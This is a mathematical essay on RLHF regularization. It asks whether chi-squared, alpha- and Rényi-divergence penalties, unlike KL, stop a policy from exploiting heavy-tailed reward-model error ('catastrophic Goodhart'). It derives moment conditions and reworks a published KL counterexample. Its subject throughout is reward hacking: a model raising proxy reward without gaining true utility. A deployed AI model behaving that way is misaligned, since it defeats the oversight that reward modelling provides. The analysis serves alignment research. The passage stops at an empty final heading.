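# Whether chi-squared and alpha-divergence penalties prevent catastrophic Goodhart when reward error has a Pareto tail

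## The problem: optimizing a reward whose error has a power-law tail

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to turn a language model that predicts text into one that behaves as people want. Developers collect human judgements of the model's responses, fit a reward model that predicts those judgements, and then train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model only approximates what people want. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, and a language model trained hard enough will find responses that score well without being what people want.

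The usual defence is to keep the trained model close to the model it started from by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows with the distance between the two. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), most RLHF implementations as of 2026 measure that distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The KL penalty is known to be vulnerable to occasional enormous errors in the reward model, which can make it fail completely. The most discussed replacement is chi-squared divergence, which penalizes making rare responses common much more heavily. Whether it does better depends on how large the errors are and how often they occur.

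### A policy choosing among outcomes

In the simplest case, a policy makes a single choice. A language model receives a prompt and produces one complete response, which we call the outcome. The policy is the probability distribution over outcomes. This one-step setup loses little generality for language models. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extends its one-step result to models that write token by token, using the fact that each token just extends the text and the reward depends only on the finished string.

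Each outcome has a true utility V, which is what people want, and a proxy reward U, which is what training optimizes. The difference between them is the error X, so that

U = V + X.

Any proxy can be split this way, so the split requires no assumptions. The substantive assumptions come later and concern how X is distributed and how it relates to V.

The base policy is the policy before optimization, and E[·] is an average under it. A new policy is fully described by its density ratio w, which is how many times more likely each outcome is under the new policy than under the base policy. Because the new policy's probabilities must sum to one, E[w] = 1. The rise in the expected proxy U over the base policy is E[(w − 1)U], and the rise in expected true utility V is E[(w − 1)V]. Since w − 1 averages to zero, these gains are the covariances of w with U and V, so optimization raises expected true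 utility exactly when the outcomes it favours tend to have higher V.

Suppose the base policy gives an ordinary answer 89.9 percent of the time (U = V = 0) and a good answer 10 percent of the time (U = V = 1). The remaining 0.1 percent of the time, it produces worthless gibberish that scores 100 because of a flaw in the reward model (V = 0, X = 100). Training could raise the probability of gibberish to 2 percent, or of good answers to 20 percent, shrinking the other probabilities in proportion. The penalty for each change depends on the divergence.

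### Four divergences

KL and chi-squared both belong to the family of f-divergences, which have the form E[f(w)] for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. KL divergence is E[w log w]. Chi-squared divergence is E[(w − 1)²], which equals E[w²] − 1. An alpha-divergence of order q, for q greater than 1, replaces the square with the q-th power:

(E[w^q] − 1) / (q(q − 1)).

At q = 2 this is half of chi-squared, and it approaches KL as q falls towards 1. Rényi divergence of order q is log E[w^q] / (q − 1), so at order 2 it equals log(1 + chi-squared).

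For the two changes in the example, the figures come out as follows.

| Change to the base policy | Proxy gain | True gain | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish from 0.1% to 2% | 1.90 | −0.002 | 0.041 | 0.361 |
| Good answers from 10% to 20% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.044 | 0.111 |

The KL penalty is about the same for both changes, but the gibberish brings about twenty times the proxy gain. Chi-squared penalizes the gibberish more than three times as heavily as the good answers, but the gibberish still ranks higher because it yields 5.3 units of proxy gain per unit of chi-squared, compared with 0.8 for the good answers. This example has only one rare outcome, with a fixed score. With a power-law error there is always a rarer outcome with a larger score, so the result depends on whether the penalty for shifting probability toward it grows faster than the reward.

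Regularization can use a penalty, where training maximizes expected U minus β times the divergence, or a budget, where it maximizes expected U among policies whose divergence stays below a fixed cap. Developers often mix the two by adjusting β during training to hold the KL near a target. The distinction matters for Rényi divergence. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021) notes that it is a one-to-one transformation of the power divergence of the same order, so a cap on either one is a cap on the other. Subtracting them from the reward gives different objectives, because Rényi divergence's logarithm makes the penalty on very large departures from the base policy comparatively small.

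Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises. It equals KL at order 1 and log(1 + chi-squared) at order 2, so KL is at most log(1 + chi-squared), which is at most chi-squared. Every policy within a chi-squared budget is therefore also within a KL budget of the same size. The converse is false, and the gap is large for rare events. If the base policy gives a set of outcomes probability 10⁻¹², a KL budget of 1 allows a new policy to raise that to about 4 percent, while a chi-squared budget of 1 allows about one in a million.

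### Light, heavy and Pareto tails

Hazra (2011), in *Essays on regular variations in classical and free setup*, calls a random variable X light-tailed if E[exp(λX)] is finite for some positive λ, and heavy-tailed if it is infinite for every positive λ. Kwa and colleagues use a slightly stronger condition for heavy tails, requiring that exp(λt) P(X > t) go to infinity as t grows, for every positive λ. Normal and exponential variables are light-tailed. A variable that exceeds t with probability exp(−√t) is heavy-tailed, but only mildly, since E[Xⁿ] is finite for every positive integer n.

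A Pareto tail is heavier than an exponential tail. A Pareto variable exceeds t with probability t^(−a) for t above 1, where a is the tail index and a smaller a means a heavier tail. With a = 2, doubling any threshold above 1 divides the chance of exceeding it by four. By contrast, an exponential variable that exceeds some level one time in a hundred exceeds twice that level one time in ten thousand, and four times that level one time in a hundred million.

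Real data seldom follow an exact power law, so the theory uses a looser condition called regular variation. *Rate-Based Causal Discovery for Heavy-Tailed Models* (Routh, 2026) gives the standard definition, in which X is regularly varying with tail index a if, for every positive c, P(X > ct)/P(X > t) tends to c^(−a) as t grows. Equivalently, P(X > t) is t^(−a) times a factor that changes more slowly than any power of t, such as a logarithm. For example, the absolute value of a Student's t variable is regularly varying, with a tail index equal to its degrees of freedom.

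The tail index a determines which moments are finite. For an exact Pareto variable, the p-th moment is the integral of t^p against the density a·t^(−a−1), which equals a/(a − p) if p is less than a and is infinite otherwise. An error with a = 2.5 has a finite mean and variance but an infinite third moment, and one with a = 1.5 has a finite mean but an infinite variance. If a is at or below 1, the mean is infinite and the base policy has no finite expected proxy reward, so we assume from here on that a is greater than 1. For regularly varying errors, the same rule holds for the positive part of X, except at p = a, where the slowly changing factor determines whether the moment is finite.

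If true utility V has a lighter tail than the error X, the proxy U has the same tail index as the error. For U to exceed a very large t, either X must come close to t by itself or V must reach some fixed fraction of t, and the probability of the second becomes negligible relative to the first as t grows. This holds even if V and X are dependent, and it implies that the highest scores come almost entirely from error.

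### The shape of the optimal policy

Under a penalty, raising w on an outcome adds proxy reward at the rate U and adds penalty at the rate β·f′(w), where f′ is the derivative of f. At an optimum the balance U − β·f′(w) must equal the same constant for every outcome that keeps some probability; otherwise, shifting probability between two outcomes would improve the objective. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, solve this condition for a broad class of divergences. In the KL case f′ is a logarithm, so its inverse is an exponential:

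w = exp(U/β) / Z, with Z = E[exp(U/β)].

Statisticians call this exponential tilting, and the normalizing constant Z makes the new probabilities sum to one.

For chi-squared, f′ is 2(w − 1), a straight line, and the solution is linear in U. A straight line eventually goes negative and a probability cannot, so the optimal policy drops every outcome below some threshold τ:

w = (U − τ)₊ / (2β),

where the subscript plus means that negative values become zero, and τ takes whatever value gives w a mean of 1. Wu and colleagues leave pure chi-squared out of their formula for this reason. The KL penalty has an infinitely steep slope at w = 0, which keeps its optimum from abandoning any outcome altogether, and chi-squared has no such barrier.

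Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, derive the corresponding form for a Rényi budget of any order q above 1, in which the weight is proportional to (U − τ)₊^(1/(q − 1)). An alpha-divergence penalty gives the same family. The weight grows like the square root of the reward at q = 3 and like its square at q = 1.5. As q approaches 1, the exponent increases without limit and the weight approaches the exponential form of KL. Zhang and colleagues credit the truncation with limiting the influence of extreme rewards. That seems to be a slip, since the truncation removes outcomes with low rewards. The influence of extreme rewards is limited because a power grows more slowly than an exponential.

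When U has a power-law tail, this difference in growth determines whether the formula defines a policy. Suppose U has an exact Pareto tail with a = 3, and set β = 10. The contribution to Z from rewards near t is exp(t/10) times 3t^(−4). It falls to about 0.00006 at t = 40, then rises without limit, reaching 0.9 at t = 200 and about 28 million at t = 400. Z is therefore infinite, and the formula does not define a policy. Raising β does not fix this, because it only moves the minimum, which is at (a + 1)β. The linear weight multiplies the same density by roughly t, which leaves a power law with tail index a − 1. This tail is heavier, but the distribution is still proper, and its mean is finite if a is greater than 2.

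A language model with a finite context window can write only finitely many responses, so the scores have a maximum and Z is finite. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and treat a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over the range it covers. If the power law extends far enough past the turning point, the tilted policy puts almost all its weight on the few highest-scoring responses, which is the practical equivalent of an infinite Z.

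### The KL result and the claim about chi-squared

Kwa and colleagues proved that if the base policy's reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then however high a reward and however small a positive KL divergence we choose, some policy has a higher expected proxy reward and a smaller KL divergence from the base policy. Expected proxy reward can therefore go to infinity as KL divergence goes to zero, and if true utility is light-tailed, expected true utility ends up no higher than under the base policy. They also showed that if error and utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, expected true utility goes to infinity as the KL penalty is relaxed.

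Catastrophic Goodhart is the case in which proxy reward grows without limit while true gain goes to zero. The term comes from *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the forum post that began the work. One reader there objected that finishing where you started is hardly a catastrophe. The reply was that the term echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses one skill while learning another, and that a policy no better aligned than its base model is a bad enough result.

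The paper discusses remedies only briefly: "Possibly, other regularization schemes would guarantee good outcomes for heavy-tailed errors". It also gives a reason to doubt this. When optimization means keeping only the outcomes whose U exceeds a threshold, with no divergence involved, the true gain still goes to zero as the threshold rises if the error is independent of V and sufficiently heavy-tailed.

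A later commenter on the forum post is far more confident, writing, "Basically, chi-squared divergence works where KL divergence doesn't." The commenter cites *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) and describes its theorem as a bound on the gap between proxy and true reward, given a minimum correlation between the two and a maximum chi-squared divergence from the base policy. The commenter's one reservation is that if a policy cannot make anything exponentially more likely than the base policy does, it is useful mainly when the base policy is already capable. The one-in-a-million ceiling computed above shows how tight that restriction can be.

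The claim needs testing for Pareto errors. Correlation requires finite variances, but a proxy with tail index below 2 has infinite variance. Zhang and colleagues prove that a Rényi budget limits proxy reward under some heavy tails, but they assume tails no heavier than exp(−t^θ) for some positive θ, up to constants, and every power law has a heavier tail than that. Research on financial and insurance risk gives another reason for caution. Analysts in that field look for the worst loss distribution within a given divergence of a fitted model, much as an optimizer looks for the highest-scoring policy near a base policy. In *EVT-Based Rate-Preserving Distributional Robustness for Tail Risk Functionals*, Deo (2025) shows that when the fitted model is heavy-tailed, a chi-squared limit still admits distributions whose extreme losses grow at a strictly faster rate than the model's.

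The answer also depends on what "works" means. In the weakest sense, a penalty works if an optimum exists, meaning that some policy attains a finite best value of proxy reward minus penalty. Under KL, no policy does so when the reward is heavy-tailed. Since the objective includes U but not V, an optimum's existence doesn't establish that V improves. Whether the true gain is positive at the optimum depends on the tails and on how error and utility vary together. A positive gain at one penalty strength might also disappear at another. As β shrinks or the budget grows, the policy puts more of its weight on the highest scores, and the true gain could keep rising, level off or fall back to zero.

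## Which moments each divergence needs for an optimum to exist

Whether an optimum exists depends on how many moments of the proxy reward U are finite, and each divergence needs a different number. For the chi-squared penalty, the candidate solution is a linear weight. When U has a Pareto tail with index a, this weight defines a proper probability distribution for any a above 1. But if a is between 1 and 2, the reweighted policy is not an optimum, because its expected proxy reward and chi-squared penalty are both infinite and the difference between them is undefined.

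### The optimum for any order above 1

For an alpha-divergence of order q, the derivative f′(w) is w^(q − 1)/(q − 1). Setting U − β·f′(w) equal to a constant and solving for w gives

w = (1 + (q − 1)(U − λ)/β)₊^(1/(q − 1)).

Here λ is the reward at which w equals 1, and its value is set so that w has a mean of 1. The policy makes outcomes that score above λ more likely and those that score below it less likely. At q = 2 this is the straight line given earlier for chi-squared, with β in place of 2β because the order-2 divergence is half of chi-squared.

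Suppose U is exactly Pareto with a = 3, mean 1.5 and variance 0.75, and set q = 2 and β = 1. Then λ is 1.5 and the weight is w = U − 0.5. An outcome that scores 1 becomes half as likely, and one that scores 100 becomes 99.5 times as likely. Expected proxy reward rises from 1.5 to 2.25, and the penalty is 0.375.

At high scores, w grows like U^(1/(q − 1)), so w·U and w^q both grow like U^(q'), where q' = q/(q − 1) is the conjugate exponent of q. Expected proxy reward is the mean of w·U, and the penalty depends on the mean of w^q. The formula therefore gives a policy with finite reward and finite penalty if the upper tail of U has a finite moment of order q'. Otherwise, both are infinite.

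### Why the moment condition is exact

This leaves open whether some other policy might do better, or might rescue the problem when the formula fails. Hölder's inequality settles the first question. Writing U₊ for U with its negative values set to zero, it gives

E[wU] ≤ E[wU₊] ≤ (E[w^q])^(1/q) · (E[U₊^q'])^(1/q').

Call the two factors on the right M and A. A policy's reward minus its penalty is then at most AM − β(M^q − 1)/(q(q − 1)). The first term grows in proportion to M and the second like M^q, so this bound has a finite maximum whenever A is finite and β is positive. Because the objective is concave in w, the policy given by the formula above is the unique optimum.

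If A is infinite, the construction behind the converse of Hölder's inequality gives policies with arbitrarily large reward. Let g equal U^(1/(q − 1)) for outcomes with scores between 0 and n, and zero elsewhere. Then E[gU] and E[g^q] both equal a number S that goes to infinity as n does. For some small constant c, we add c·S^(−1/q)·g to the density ratio and scale the base policy down so that the total probability stays 1. This moves at most c of the probability, and E[w^q] is at most (1 + c)^q for every n. The added reward is c·S^(1/q'), which grows without bound as n increases. Since we can make the divergence as small as we like by shrinking c, neither a large β nor a tight divergence budget keeps the reward bounded.

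An order-q divergence with q above 1 therefore gives a finite optimal value exactly when E[U₊^q'] is finite. For an exact Pareto tail, that means

a > q/(q − 1), or equivalently q > a/(a − 1).

The same condition follows from the optimal policy's tail. Multiplying a Pareto density with tail index a by U^(1/(q − 1)) lowers the index to a − 1/(q − 1), and the new policy has a finite mean only if this new index is above 1.

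| Divergence | Penalty at large w grows like | What U must have | Pareto tail index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order below 1 | at most w | an upper limit | none suffices |
| KL (order 1) | w log w | a finite exponential moment | none suffices |
| Order 1.5 | w^1.5 | a finite third moment | a > 3 |
| Chi-squared (order 2) | w² | a finite second moment | a > 2 |
| Order 3 | w³ | a finite moment of order 1.5 | a > 1.5 |
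| Capped density ratio | infinite above the cap | a finite mean | a > 1 |

The right-hand column can also guide the choice of order. A reward with a = 3 needs an order above 1.5, one with a = 1.5 needs an order above 3, and one with a = 1.1 needs an order above 11.

### The ends of the table

For orders q between 0 and 1, no optimum exists for any reward without an upper limit, even a light-tailed one, because the divergence can never exceed 1/(q(1 − q)). At q = 0.5, for example, a policy can move all its probability to outcomes that score above a million for a penalty of at most 4β. Replacing the penalty with a fixed limit on the divergence also fails. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* shows this for some other divergences whose penalty grows only in proportion to w. For example, a limit of 0.1 on triangular discrimination, the mean of (w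 − 1)²/(w + 1), allows about 9.5 percent of the probability to lie above any threshold.

Under a KL penalty, whether an optimum exists can depend on β. The best value is β log E[exp(U/β)]. For an exponentially distributed reward with mean 1, this is finite only if β is above 1. For a Pareto reward, it is infinite at every β. For orders above 1, β affects how good the optimum is but not whether it exists.

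At the other end, the developer caps the density ratio w at some constant C. Expected proxy reward is then at most C·E[U₊], which is finite if the mean is. The best policy gives weight C to the highest-scoring 1/C of outcomes and zero to the rest. Best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and returns the one with the highest score, also caps w, because it makes no outcome more than n times as likely. For a Pareto reward, its expected score grows roughly like n^(1/a). With a = 2, the base policy averages 2, best-of-100 averages about 18, and best-of-10,000 averages about 180.

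If a is 1 or less, no divergence penalty helps, because the base policy already has infinite expected proxy reward at zero divergence. The developer would have to change the reward, for instance by clipping it.

With finitely many responses, every moment is finite and an optimum always exists, but that optimum can depend heavily on the few highest scores. If a Pareto reward is cut off at a large maximum score M, its second moment is about 3 when a = 3 and about 3√M when a = 1.5. If β is large enough that the order-2 optimum drops no outcomes, its net gain is the variance of U divided by 2β. Raising M from 10,000 to a million therefore barely changes this gain when a = 3, but multiplies it by about ten when a = 1.5. In the second case, the optimum is finite, but its value depends mainly on scores too rare to appear in ordinary sampling.

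### When the tail index sits exactly on the boundary

Suppose the reward error has a tail of t^(−a)L(t), where L is slowly varying. Its moment of order a is finite exactly when the integral of L(t)/t converges. For an exact Pareto tail, L is constant and the integral grows like log t, so the moment is infinite. If L(t) is 1/(log t)², the integral converges. With a = 2, the chi-squared penalty therefore has an optimum for a tail of t^(−2)/(log t)² but not for a tail of t^(−2).

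This makes little difference in practice. For an exact Pareto reward with a = 2, the second moment up to a cutoff M is 2 log M, so multiplying M by ten adds only about 4.6. It would also be very hard to distinguish the two tails using ordinary samples.

### Mixing chi-squared with KL

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a penalty that adds chi-squared and KL together, for use in a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a language model on human preferences without a separate reward model, using the policy's density ratio w in place of the reward. This requires each value of w to correspond to one reward. Chi-squared alone doesn't meet that requirement, because every response below the threshold has w = 0 whatever its reward. Adding KL meets it by keeping w above zero for every response.

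A penalty that mixes KL and chi-squared needs the same moments as chi-squared alone. A finite second moment is enough because the mixed penalty is at least as large as its chi-squared part. Adding KL does not relax the requirement, because KL never exceeds chi-squared. If a sequence of policies reaches unlimited reward at bounded chi-squared divergence, the mixed penalty also stays bounded along that sequence. KL affects the weights near zero, but whether an optimum exists depends on the weights at very high scores.

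Huang and colleagues use chi-squared for a different reason, to control the error from limited data when the model has seen few human judgements of the kinds of response it is learning to write. They assume that true rewards lie between 0 and a fixed maximum, so an optimum always exists in their setting. The amount of data needed to compete with a comparison policy depends on how well the base policy covers it, which they measure by the average density ratio under the comparison policy. In the notation used here, this is E[w²], or one plus chi-squared. Their guarantee against overoptimization depends on this link between chi-squared and statistical uncertainty, and it does not cover power-law errors in the reward.

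### The same problem in finance

Researchers in finance encountered these conditions well before anyone applied them to language models. Dey and Juneja (2012), in *Incorporating fat tails in financial models using entropic divergence measures*, consider an analyst who has fitted a model to an asset but believes the mean should be higher. Among distributions with the desired mean, the analyst looks for the one closest to the fitted model. This is the regularized reward problem with expected reward held fixed and divergence minimized.

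Dey and Juneja's example is a variable X with density proportional to (1 + x)^(−α) for x above 0. Integrating a density lowers its exponent by one, so the tail index is a = α − 1. Under KL the only candidate solution is an exponential tilt, but any upward tilt makes the mean infinite, so no solution exists when the target mean is above the original. Dey and Juneja then truncated the distribution at a value M and solved the problem again. As M goes to infinity, the KL divergence of the solution goes to zero while its mean stays at the target. Twelve years later, Kwa and colleagues proved essentially the same result for heavy-tailed rewards in general.

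Polynomial divergence, their name for E[w^q], does have a solution. For orders q = 1 + 1/n, where n is a whole number, they give the condition n < α − 2. In terms of the tail index a, this is a > n + 1, where n + 1 is the conjugate exponent of q. For chi-squared, n = 1 and the condition is again a > 2.

The paper also gives a ceiling on how far the mean can rise, which might suggest that polynomial divergence works only for modest changes. For the density above and chi-squared, the ceiling is 2(a − 1)/(a − 2) times the original mean. With a = 3, the original mean is 0.5 and the ceiling is 2. The formula printed in the paper gives a lower ceiling and fits a Pareto variable that starts at 1 instead of 0.

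This ceiling arises because Dey and Juneja require the untruncated weight formula to be nonnegative at every outcome. As the target mean rises, the weight at X = 0 falls, reaching zero at the ceiling. Beyond that point the optimal policy must assign zero weight to low outcomes, a case their theorem does not cover. With truncation, the weight is proportional to (X − τ)₊, and for a = 3 the new mean is 2 + 3τ, so every higher mean is attainable. A mean of 5, ten times the original, requires τ = 1 and a chi-squared divergence of 31.

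Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On Distributionally Robust Extreme Value Analysis*, include the truncation. They maximize the expected value of X over all distributions within a given Rényi divergence of a reference model. For orders above 1, their solution has the truncated-power form derived above.

### What a divergence budget lets in

The moment condition can also be understood in terms of which tails a divergence budget allows. If some policy within the budget has an infinite mean proxy reward, the best expected proxy reward is infinite. *What's in a ball?* (Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer, 2015) shows which tails a budget allows in risk analysis, where the set of models within a fixed divergence of a reference model is called a ball.

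They first show that shrinking the ball does not rid it of heavy-tailed models. If some model with a heavier tail than the reference lies at a finite divergence from it, then every ball of positive radius around the reference contains a model with the same tail behaviour as that heavier-tailed model. This matches the derivation above, where the size of the budget did not affect whether the best value was finite.

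A KL ball of any size around a power law contains distributions with infinite means. A distribution essentially needs only a finite average of log X to have finite KL divergence from a power law, which is a far weaker condition than a finite mean. Blanchet and Murthy give examples of distributions in a KL ball whose tail probabilities fall only like a power of log x.

An order-q ball is much more restrictive. Kruse and colleagues find that it contains power laws with somewhat heavier tails than the reference, but nothing heavier-tailed than a power law. They state the limit as a density exponent, which converts to a tail index of a(q − 1)/q = a/q'. The ball contains power laws with an index above this value and excludes those with an index below it. If a is above q', all the power laws in the ball have finite means.

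For chi-squared the limit is a/2, and *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* gets the same value by a different method. It examines how the largest probability that any model in the ball assigns to values above x behaves as x grows. In a chi-squared ball this worst-case tail has half the original index, but in a KL ball it falls only like 1/log x, which is slower than any power law.

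The paper applies this approach to 2,167 Danish fire insurance claims from the 1980s, whose largest losses fit a tail index of 2.03. Chi-squared would halve that index to 1.015, so the worst-case mean would be barely finite. The paper instead uses an order of 2.86, chosen to match the statistical uncertainty in the estimated tail, which gives a worst-case index of about 1.32. For data like these, a small error in the estimated index could change whether a chi-squared optimum exists.

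The policy that maximizes expected proxy reward has a lighter tail than the heaviest one the budget permits. With a = 3 and chi-squared, the budget permits tail indices down to 1.5, but the optimal policy's index is 2. The indices differ because the worst-case tail uses the most extreme model at each threshold separately, while a single policy has to divide its budget among all thresholds.

The choice of order matters much less when the tail is lighter than a power law. A lognormal variable is heavy-tailed but has finite moments of every order, so any q above 1 gives an optimum. Kruse and colleagues consider such divergences too restrictive for lognormal models, because the ball then excludes power laws, which a risk analyst may want to allow for. They construct a divergence that grows faster than KL but more slowly than any power of w above the first, and show that it still keeps the worst-case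 mean finite. Someone training a policy has less reason to want a permissive ball, but the construction shows that a penalty much weaker than chi-squared can still give an optimum when the tail is lognormal.

### Rényi budgets under a power law

Zhang and colleagues apply these ideas to RLHF, and their results need different assumptions about the tail. Their lemma on the form of the optimal policy under a Rényi budget of order q assumes a finite moment of order q', for the same reason as above. If the highest possible reward has positive probability m under the base policy and the budget is at least −log m, the optimal policy puts all its probability on outcomes with that reward. Otherwise, it uses the whole budget and has the truncated-power form. A Pareto reward has no highest value, so it always falls under the second case, and the lemma covers it whenever a is above q'.

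Their theorem on the size of the reward gain does not cover this case because it requires tails no heavier than exp(−t^θ) (sub-Weibull tails). For such rewards, the gain is at most a constant times (D + c)^(1/θ), plus another constant, where D is the Rényi divergence and c depends on θ and the order of the divergence. With θ = 0.5, the bound grows roughly like the square of the divergence.

The sub-Weibull bound could not hold for a Pareto reward even with different constants. One counterexample is the policy that samples from the base policy but keeps only outcomes with U above t. Its density ratio is 1/P(U > t) on those outcomes and zero elsewhere, so E[w^q] is P(U > t)^(1 − q). Taking the logarithm and dividing by q − 1 gives a Rényi divergence of −log P(U > t), whatever the order. For a Pareto tail this is a·log t. A Rényi budget of ε therefore lets the policy keep only outcomes above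 t = e^(ε/a), and its expected reward grows exponentially with the budget. With a = 3 and a budget of 10, the threshold is 28 and the expected reward is 42, compared with 1.5 under the base policy. The expected reward at any fixed budget is still finite if a is above q', but it grows with the budget much faster than the bound would allow.

### Why a Rényi penalty fails

Because of this exponential growth, no optimum exists under a penalty, though one still exists under a budget. The policy that keeps only outcomes above t has an expected reward greater than t and a penalty of βa log t, so its net value exceeds t − βa log t, which goes to infinity with t. Raising the Rényi order does not help, because this policy has the same divergence at every order. With a = 3, chi-squared has an optimum under either a penalty or a budget, but order-2 Rényi divergence has one only under a budget.

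In the earlier example with a = 3 and β = 10, keeping only outcomes above t gives an expected reward of 1.5t. Once t passes about 92, this policy has a higher Rényi-penalized value than the base policy. At that threshold, it keeps about one outcome in 780,000, and its expected reward is 138 with a Rényi penalty of about 136. A chi-squared penalty with the same β would be about 7.8 million.

The failure also occurs for tails lighter than power laws. For a tail of exp(−t^θ), the policy that keeps only outcomes above t has a Rényi divergence of t^θ from the base policy, which grows more slowly than t if θ is below 1. The penalized objective is therefore unbounded for the heavy-tailed sub-Weibull rewards that Zhang and colleagues study, and for any other reward that is heavy-tailed in the sense Kwa and colleagues use. KL penalties fail for the same class of rewards. If the error is also independent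 of true utility and heavy-tailed enough, the thresholding result of Kwa and colleagues implies that the gain in true utility goes to zero as t rises. This is catastrophic Goodhart, although these policies end up far from the base policy, whereas the KL examples stay close to it.

A budget on the Rényi divergence and a penalty on it can have different optimal policies because the divergence takes the logarithm of E[w^q]. Lagrange multipliers turn a cap on a convex function of w into a penalty on that function, and E[w^q] is convex. Zhang and colleagues attach the multiplier to E[w^q] when they prove their lemma, but for training they subtract β times the Rényi divergence itself and call this the Lagrangian form of the budgeted problem. The two objectives can share a stationary point, where small changes to the policy bring no first-order improvement, but under the Rényi penalty that point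 need not be the best policy overall.

A training run might still stay near such a point. In the example with a = 3 and β = 10, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits any policy's proxy gain to 0.87 times the square root of its chi-squared divergence, while the order-2 Rényi penalty is 10 log(1 + chi-squared). The penalty exceeds this limit whenever the chi-squared divergence is between 0.01 and 10,000, so a run that starts at the base policy and moves in small steps would have to pass through much worse policies to reach the unbounded region. This barrier depends on β being large compared with the spread of the rewards, and with β = 1 the inequality no longer guarantees one. Penalizing E[w^q] directly, or putting a fixed cap on the Rényi divergence, keeps the best value finite without relying on a barrier, provided that a is above q'.

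## Whether the KL counterexample survives under chi-squared

When the proxy reward has a Pareto tail with index 2 or less, no chi-squared penalty or budget keeps expected proxy reward bounded. This does not settle whether the true gain also vanishes. Kwa and colleagues proved that it can under KL by constructing a family of policies. Computing the chi-squared divergence of those policies shows when the construction still works.

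### How the construction works under KL

Let c be a constant and t a threshold larger than c. The base policy scores above t with small probability s = P(U > t). The new policy raises this probability to p = c/t and scales down the probability of all other outcomes so that the total stays 1. Relative probabilities within each of the two groups don't change. The density ratio w is therefore p/s for outcomes above t and (1 − p)/(1 − s) for the rest.

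The proxy gain is the probability moved times the difference between the two groups' average scores:

(p − s) · (E[U | U > t] − E[U | U ≤ t]).

If U is shifted so that its base mean is zero, the average score above t is more than t and the average score of the rest is below zero, so the gain is more than (c/t − s)·t, or c − ts. Because U has a finite mean, ts goes to zero as t grows, so the gain is at least c in the limit. For an exact Pareto tail, the average score above t is a·t/(a − 1), so the gain tends to ca/(a − 1). This is 3c when a = 1.5 and 1.5c when a = 3.

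The KL divergence of the new policy has one term for each group:

p log(p/s) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − s)).

The second term goes to zero because p and s do. The first is at most (c/t)·log(1/s). Because the tail is heavy, for any positive ε, s exceeds exp(−εt) once t is large enough, so log(1/s) is less than εt and the first term is less than cε. The KL divergence therefore goes to zero while the gain stays at c or more. Since c can be any positive number, this proves the result for KL.

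This argument is about distributions over scores, but a language model generates tokens. Kwa and colleagues connect the two in their Theorem 3. They multiply the probability of each complete response by the value of w for its score, which gives a new distribution over responses. They then define a policy whose next-token probabilities are this distribution's conditional probabilities given the preceding tokens, so sampling from the policy reproduces the distribution exactly. Responses with the same score keep their relative probabilities, so the KL divergence between the distributions over responses equals the one between the distributions over scores. It also equals the sum of the expected KL divergences at each token, so the average per token is no larger.

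Among all policies at a given KL divergence, the highest expected true utility V comes from an exponential tilt in V. If V is light-tailed, this maximum is finite and falls to the base policy's mean as the KL divergence goes to zero. If V is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, for example, the true gain is at most σ√(2·KL). The policies constructed above therefore have true gains that vanish or turn negative, while their proxy gains grow without limit (Corollary 1 of the paper).

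### The same policies priced in chi-squared

For a policy that changes only the probability of exceeding t, chi-squared simplifies to

(p − s)² / (s(1 − s)).

With p = c/t and a Pareto tail s = t^(−a), the chi-squared divergence is approximately c²t^(a − 2) for large t. If a is below 2, it goes to zero as t grows, as KL does. If a equals 2, it approaches c², and if a is above 2, it grows without limit.

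With a = 1.5 and c = 10/3, the proxy gain is about 10. If t is one million, the base policy exceeds t once in a billion responses, and the new policy once in 300,000. The chi-squared divergence is about 0.011. Raising t a hundredfold leaves the gain unchanged and cuts the divergence to a tenth of that value.

Kwa and colleagues illustrate their theorem with a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom (a = 3). They set the probability of a score above t to t^(−0.8) instead of c/t, so the proxy gain grows with t instead of levelling off. (Their caption says the proxy gain tends to 1 when the probability is 1/t. The limit should be 1.5, since the average score above t is about 1.5t.) The chi-squared divergence of these policies grows like t^1.4, faster than the proxy gain, so a chi-squared penalty prevents the failure that KL allows in this example.

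| Base policy's reward | Threshold t | Proxy gain | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, a = 1.5 | 10⁴ | 10 | 0.0016 | 0.11 |
| Pareto, a = 1.5 | 10⁶ | 10 | 0.000024 | 0.011 |
| Pareto, a = 1.5 | 10⁸ | 10 | 0.0000003 | 0.0011 |
| Student t, a = 3 | 10² | 3.8 | 0.23 | 570 |
| Student t, a = 3 | 10⁴ | 9.5 | 0.012 | 360,000 |
| Student t, a = 3 | 10⁶ | 24 | 0.00046 | 230 million |

When a = 3, no policy can get around the chi-squared penalty, because the Cauchy–Schwarz limit on proxy gain applies whenever U has a finite variance. For an exact Pareto reward with a = 3, any policy with a proxy gain of 10 has a chi-squared divergence of at least 224.

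For a divergence of order q, the same calculation gives E[w^q] − 1 of roughly

c^q · t^(a(q − 1) − q).

The divergence goes to zero exactly when the tail index a is below q/(q − 1), the conjugate exponent q' of the order q. With a = 1.5, the divergence scales as t to the power −0.5 at order 2, zero at order 3 and 0.5 at order 4, so order 4 stops the construction but chi-squared, which is order 2, does not. With a = 3, the power is already positive at order 2, so chi-squared stops the construction, but order 1.2 does not because the power is −0.6. As q falls to 1, the power approaches −1 for any tail index, which matches the KL divergence of order (log t)/t.

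The comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic* that chi-squared "works where KL divergence doesn't" is therefore correct for the paper's example but not for errors with a tail index below 2.

### Other policies that exploit the same gap

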